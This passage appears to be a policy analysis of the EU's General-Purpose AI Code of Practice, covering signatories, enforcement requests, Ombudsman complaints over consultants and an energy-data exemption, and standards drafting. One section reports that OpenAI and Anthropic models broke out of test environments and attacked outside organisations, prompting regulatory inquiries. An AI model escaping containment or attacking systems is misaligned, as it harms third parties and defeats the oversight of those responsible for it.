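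Nemitz and Oueslati also predict that American judges will treat a failure to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care, and that companies will pay punitive damages for harm they could have avoided. This is speculative. American courts accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to treat a voluntary European document the same way.

They also argue that companies habitually complain about rules and then comply. Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers fought emission limits and then met them. These examples are good reasons to doubt a company that calls a rule unworkable. But those rules were compulsory, while the code is voluntary, so Meta could decline to sign it.

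### Which companies signed

According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025, when the second draft was the latest version, that it would not sign. The announcement gave Meta leverage over the third draft, published in March, only if the company was still willing to sign in return for concessions. Nemitz and Oueslati think the decision had little to do with the text, and that US companies were also using refusal as a way to show support for their government.

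Meta confirmed its refusal on 18 July, eight days after the final text came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the company had reviewed the code carefully and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). His reasons were "legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025).

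Trade associations had made the complaint about scope all spring, and it was fair about some measures, such as outside evaluation before release. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the code has only the Act's vaguer wording to go by. However, a signatory may also be unsure what happens if it breaks a promise that the Act does not require.

On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president told Reuters (2025) that Microsoft would probably sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August, had about 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI.

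| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Safety and security only | xAI |

All the large companies on the first list of signatories are still listed. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but is no longer on it. Apple and Silo AI, which the AI Office had invited to the provider workshops, have not signed, nor have the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

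xAI accepted the chapter with by far the most commitments and refused the two that apply to every provider. Its choice fits the claim that companies minded the copyright rules more than the safety rules. It does not explain why xAI also refused the transparency chapter, which is mostly a form to fill in.

### Whether the threat worked

Meta refused to sign despite the concessions in the third draft and the final text. Its refusal does not disprove the theory that the chairs made concessions to get signatures, because they may have wanted those of Google, Microsoft or OpenAI.

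CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon and Google, called the code's burden on providers disproportionate on the day the final text came out. Three weeks later, both companies were on the list of signatories. They evidently preferred signing the code to proving compliance in another way. They might have accepted a stricter code, though nobody outside the companies knows how much stricter.

The copyright chapter offers a rough test of how close companies were to refusing to sign. Between March and July, the chairs tightened its rules on opt-outs, piracy sites and infringing output, against the wishes of several companies. If companies had been close to refusing, this should have driven many of them away, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the chapter. At most, the tighter wording deterred xAI and Meta, and Meta had announced its refusal long before. The four companies probably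 did not accept the copyright rules in exchange for looser safety rules, since they could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

The chairs therefore probably had more room than they feared. But they could not have known this in spring 2025, and even an empty threat could have changed the text. There is no record of the chairs dropping a measure because a named company said it would otherwise refuse to sign, so the case for this kind of influence remains circumstantial.

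### A stricter code without signatures

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more power than it was using. They said it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, "potentially in a more rigorous version", which would make the code's measures the official way to assess compliance.

At the time, Article 56 let the Commission give a code general validity through an implementing act (a formal decision that fills in the details of an EU law), regardless of how many companies had signed. But nothing in Article 56 allowed the Commission to tighten the chairs' text before approving it. Approval also needed the support of a committee of member state representatives, and Poland and the Czech Republic wanted to delay the Act.

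Nemitz and Oueslati were right that a company cannot escape the law by refusing to sign the code. But even if approval had given the code general validity, companies such as Meta could still have complied with the law without following the code's measures.

To bind every provider, the Commission would have had to issue common rules of its own. The Act allowed but did not require this if the code was late or inadequate, and a lack of signatures was not among the conditions. Nemitz and Oueslati, however, wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if Big Tech did not adhere. The Commission found the code adequate even though Meta had refused to sign.

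The Commission's bargaining position was strongest before July 2025, when it could still have threatened to write binding rules if companies obstructed the code. But companies had reason to doubt that threat, because carrying it out would have meant letting the work of the Commission's own experts fail. The 2026 amending law then removed the power to give a code general validity, so the Commission has less to threaten companies with if the code is ever revised.

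### The first requests for information

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

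The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

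Virkkunen explained the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The code's safety chapter covers all of these subjects, including the outside evaluation that providers had resisted.

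The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries, or none. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies. The same day, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

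A company that ignores a request for information can expect another, and then a fine for not answering. The Commission can also test the model or order the company to take specific measures. Fines for breaking the Act's substantive duties are the last resort.

### How signatories and others fare

The European Commission promised signatories greater predictability in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Article 101 of the Act supports the expectation about fines, because it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has not yet fined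 a provider under these rules, so nobody knows how large the reduction would be.

The evidence on scrutiny is mixed. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter by September, so at least ten of the 30-odd companies that got copyright questions had not signed it, though the rest may have. According to Virkkunen, scrutiny depended on whether a company had published its summary and answered informal questions.

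Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request on safety, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Signatories have such a dialogue through the Signatory Taskforce, so some may have avoided a request by signing. But Virkkunen did not name the companies that had been in close dialogue with the Commission, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

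Companies that did not sign the code may have gained less freedom than they hoped. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The law requires non-signatories to comply with the Act, not with the chapters, some of which go further. If the AI Office judges these companies by the chapters anyway, Meta will have to explain every departure from them, even though it refused to sign the code.

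The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblower reports and reports from downstream providers. These matter most for companies that have not signed the code, because the Office has fewer promises to hold them to and needs other ways to learn what they do.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of the Act

The most serious inquiries so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

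Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named neither company but confirmed that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

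A Commission spokesperson later described further questions, according to a report by the news service Rapporteur that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

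On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the escapes. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were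 already on sale. Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but a court may disagree.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than the Act clearly requires, because the code's safety chapter covers development and includes tests at set points during it. The AI Office can ask them about those promises, but it can fine them only for breaking the Act or obstructing its inquiries, not for breaking the code. If the research exemption applies, a signatory and a company that refused to sign would be in much the same position.

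### Calls for full enforcement

In November 2026, three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, and said the Commission should follow up its requests with every step available, from testing models to removing them from the market. According to Uuk's summary, the groups also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

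Two of these groups had criticised the drafting of the code and now want the Commission to enforce it. These positions are consistent, since enforcing a weak code may protect people better than ignoring a strict one. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that Bengio, one of the chairs, joined Russell and several members of Parliament in another open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the pace and staffing of enforcement had already drawn criticism by early October.

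Reliance on companies' own accounts is also central to a paper by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, published in *Internet Policy Review* on 21 August 2026. They compared the AI Act and the code with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they conclude that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of AI governance, which obey the rules and help decide how the rules work. The companies supply much of the technical expertise and own the computing infrastructure on which public bodies increasingly depend. Oleart and Flores Moleón warn that this strengthens established companies and leaves less room for democratic decisions.

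The Signatory Taskforce fits this description well, because companies there help interpret measures that the AI Office will later hold them to. Campaign groups instead sit on the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act in general and so is further from the details of the code. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a critic of the code's treatment of discrimination, became one of the Forum's two co-chairs in November.

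The events of autumn 2026 fit the theory less well. A company that was a partner in regulation would not expect the AI Office to reject its voluntary documents and prepare a formal investigation. But the Office still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic to tell it what happened in their test environments, and will have trouble contradicting them unless it can examine the models and records itself.

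## Complaints to the European Ombudsman

Critics of the code also complained to the European Ombudsman, the independent office that investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Campaign groups objected to the consultants who supported the drafting, and a member of the European Parliament objected to an exemption on energy use in the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory filed a related complaint about technical standards for AI.

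### What the Ombudsman can do

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, can put written questions to the Commission, inspect its documents and publish its replies. In the case about standards, she sent a letter in September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, giving the Commission a month to hand over documents and until January to answer 13 questions. She can see confidential material but needs the Commission's agreement to pass it on.

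After an inquiry, the European Ombudsman can find maladministration and recommend a remedy. She cannot enforce her decisions, as the environmental law charity ClientEarth explains in a note on its own complaint. She therefore could not cancel the consultants' contract or remove text from the code.

The Commission does not always follow the Ombudsman's recommendations. She asked it to reconsider its refusal to release a report on how the platform X complies with EU digital rules, but it did not. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, she closed the inquiry by confirming maladministration and expressing regret.

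The European Ombudsman's inquiries cover the conduct of EU institutions, not companies. A finding that the Commission had hired the wrong consultants would be evidence about access to the drafting, but it would not show that Google or Microsoft had changed the text. The documents she inspected might show whether they had.

### The consultants behind the drafting process

The Commission hired three organisations to support the AI Office during the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy that led the group; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. In their April 2025 investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl listed each contractor's ties to companies developing general-purpose models.

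| Organisation | Ties to providers |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt the AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and is a partner of Amazon's cloud business |
| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture calls itself "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others |
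| CEPS | Its corporate members include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to task forces and a say in research priorities |

The two groups announced a complaint to the Ombudsman on 4 June 2025, five weeks before the final text came out. They said the Commission had not answered questions arising from their investigation, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They also argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

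Earlier reports said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That may be literally true if the French companies, not Microsoft, paid for the Copilot work, but Wavestone still benefits when more companies buy Copilot. It also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules increase demand for that advice, so its commercial interests did not all favour a weaker code.

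The case against CEPS is weaker. At the published rates, the five technology companies together would pay it €75,000 to €150,000 a year before tax. That gets them some attention from its researchers, but CEPS does not sell the companies' products.

Insiders told the investigators that the three organisations in the consulting consortium managed relations with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions and input. They would also review or summarise the written comments used in the drafting. Wavestone declined to say what the consortium did, citing its customers' "right to privacy", and the other two did not reply.

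Summarising is the task with the most room for bias. The chairs could hardly have studied each of the more than 1,600 written submissions closely, and whoever condensed them could have made an objection look more widespread than it was or left it out. Nobody has accused the consultants of doing this. The chairs also heard participants directly and could go back to the original submissions. Outsiders could compare the summaries with the submissions only if the Commission released the summaries.

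### Whether the ties amounted to a conflict of interest

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the institutions spend money, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect or endanger its ability to work "in an independent, impartial and objective manner". The tender documents contained a similar condition. The complaint described a broader rule, under which a consultancy with a vested commercial interest should not get the contract. The regulation also requires a link between the interest and the work.

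The investigators consulted Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has co-written a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament. He said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". But he added that the ties could still compromise the consultants, and that the arrangement might be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view" even if it was legal.

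Demmke thought it important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself. A check in 2022, the year of the consortium's framework contract, would have found neither tie, because Microsoft had not yet chosen Wavestone for the Copilot work and Accenture had not yet bought Intellera. The Commission asked bidders for the later contract, on the code itself, whether they had a conflict of interest, but their answers are not public.

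The campaign groups could cite a precedent. In 2020 the Commission paid BlackRock, the American asset manager, to study how bank supervision should take account of environmental and social factors, although BlackRock invests in the sector concerned. The previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant", according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. She called it "questionable" to conclude that there was no legal reason to exclude the company. She also noted that BlackRock's unusually low offer could look like an attempt to influence an area that mattered to its clients.

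Yet O'Reilly did not find maladministration. She thought the rules were too vague for officials to identify more than a narrow range of conflicts of interest, and asked the Commission to improve its guidelines and review the legal definition. The precedent therefore helps the campaign groups more politically than legally. The cases also differ in two ways that favour the Commission. BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas the chairs, not Wavestone's consortium, wrote the code. Nobody has alleged that the consortium bid unusually low, either.

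A later case went better for the complainants. The European Ombudsman (2023) looked into a contract the Commission had given to a consultancy specialising in competition law to study EU merger policy. The Commission ended the contract during the inquiry because people might see the result as biased, so the Ombudsman closed the case.

That remedy can help only while the work is still under way. The merger case took 201 days from complaint to outcome. At the same pace, an inquiry into the code's consultants would have ended just before Christmas 2025, more than five months after the chairs had finished.

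The Ombudsman does not appear to have published any outcome in the consultants' case. In 2026 Anjinho named three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess bids for EU funding, and the energy provisions of the code. The consultants' case was not among them, so either she never opened an inquiry into it or the inquiry had already ended.

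In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's AI envoy, another case of alleged conflict of interest (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). In June, four groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had written to the Commission about Snabe's outside interests.

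### An exemption for missing energy data

The energy complaint is narrower and easier to test, because it concerns whether one exemption in the code contradicts one sentence of the law. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The code exempts them in some cases where the data is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen on 29 July 2025 to object. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported that Lagodinsky considered the exemption a last-minute addition that contradicted the legal text.

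Lagodinsky has the better argument on the wording. The Act already allows an estimate when measurements are missing. The code adds a case in which the provider gives no figure at all.

The obvious defence is that an estimate also needs data, and a company that rents computing power may not be able to get it from the owner of the data centre. But a rough estimate needs surprisingly little:

energy = (C ÷ r) × p × k

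Here C is the number of operations used in training, r the number one chip performs per second, p the power a chip draws, and k an allowance for cooling and other equipment. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draw one kilowatt. The chips alone would use about 6,900 megawatt-hours. If the company does not know what the rest of the data centre consumes, it might add 10 to 50 per cent, for a total of 7,600 to 10,400 megawatt-hours.

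That range is wide, but it is an estimate. Providers must document the computing used in training anyway, and a company usually knows what kind of chips it has rented. It should therefore rarely be impossible to give an estimate, especially for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own data centres. The exemption may do little harm if the AI Office insists on a good reason each time, but it does more harm if companies can simply report that they lack the data.

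The public would not see the figure in either case, but the exemption affects what the AI Office can learn and therefore any EU policy that relies on such figures.

### The Commission's answer and the inquiry

Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix the problem in its adequacy assessment. Three days after the letter, the Commission found the code adequate. It later replied that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (30 October 2025).

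In its answer, the Commission confused the power to rewrite the code with the power to assess it. It was right that it could not rewrite the chairs' text, but it could assess each measure, and it is hard to see how else anyone could judge whether the whole code covers the legal duties. Rejecting the entire code over one line about energy would have been disproportionate, but the Commission had other options. If it had found a gap, it could have asked the chairs for a correction before giving its opinion. It could also have said in the opinion that the Act still requires an estimate from every provider.

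Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, under case number 3162/2025/MIK (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity by an implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested so that the code would apply uniformly across the EU. That alone would have been an odd remedy, because approving the code unamended would have extended the exemption across the EU too. The 2026 amending law then made the question moot.

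The European Ombudsman announced the closure of the inquiry on 8 October 2026 in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Encouragement is weaker than a recommendation, and the Commission can keep the exemption.

According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has ordered a study on measuring AI's energy use in training and everyday operation, which could lead to a common method and perhaps an energy label. A common method would make it harder for a provider to argue that it cannot produce an estimate. But the Commission says that a full picture requires data on computing, electricity and hardware, and providers claiming the exemption would lack this kind of information.

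### Who asked for the exemption

No public record shows who asked for the exemption. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation quotes no lobbying papers that deal with energy, and it was published in April 2025, too early to cover a change made in the last weeks of drafting. If Lagodinsky was right that the exemption was added at the last minute, it appeared in no published draft where other participants could have seen it.

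Providers did have access in those weeks, through the workshops and their early view of the text. But without a known request, nobody can say whether the text moved towards what a company wanted. Someone may simply have told the chairs about small developers who rent their computers and cannot get the figures. A company may have pointed this out, and may have been right. This passage conflicts with the Act more clearly than any other disputed passage in the code, but it also has the weakest evidence of lobbying.

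The duty was what remained of a broader set of environmental provisions that Parliament had backed in June 2023. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a study of EU law on AI and data centres, traces how negotiators diluted those provisions, particularly the ones on risk assessments and on the energy that models consume in use. It does not attribute the dilution to any lobby. The chairs therefore already had a short list of energy duties to work with when they added an exemption to one of them.

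### Technical standards for AI

Harmonised standards carry more legal weight than the code, so anyone who thinks the code was drafted too privately has more reason to worry about how the standards are drafted.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for AI, mainly for high-risk systems. They gave the job to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its decisions are not purely technical, because standardising a bias check on a recruitment tool, for example, requires deciding how much unequal treatment is tolerable.

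CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for its January 2025 report *Bias baked in* and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

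The true shares may differ, because these counts include only people who advertise their role, and consultants looking for clients have more reason to do that than trade unionists. But the Commission acknowledged that industry has the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society is better represented than in other work on product safety. More than half of the company representatives were European, though the American companies Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

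Multinationals have another advantage, because they can join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch. An anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, confirmed on the record that experts from one company who represented different countries defended each other's comments.

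| | The code | AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 13 independent experts, named in the drafts | Committee members, many of them from companies |
| Participants | Public list of organisations, but not of individuals | No public list |
| Working texts | Three published drafts | Not public |
| Legal benefit | Helps a company demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity |

By these measures, the code was drafted more openly than the standards at JTC 21. Companies lobbied the people who wrote the code, whereas their employees help write the JTC 21 standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts from a blank page and that companies with an internal policy to contribute "can set the frame".

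Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the standards organisations' work transparent, balanced or accountable. The Commission had told the group that it "is not responsible for the content" these organisations produce, or for how they produce it. It also said data protection and copyright prevented wider release of the committee's minutes.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in her letter of September 2025 that this position seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission must subject the work on them to "detailed monitoring". She asked the Commission for the names and affiliations of the committee's members, and for its view on applying rules on balance, conflicts of interest and transparency like those for its own expert groups.

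On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced the result in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed her request to the Commission, which had said it was not responsible for how the standards organisations work.
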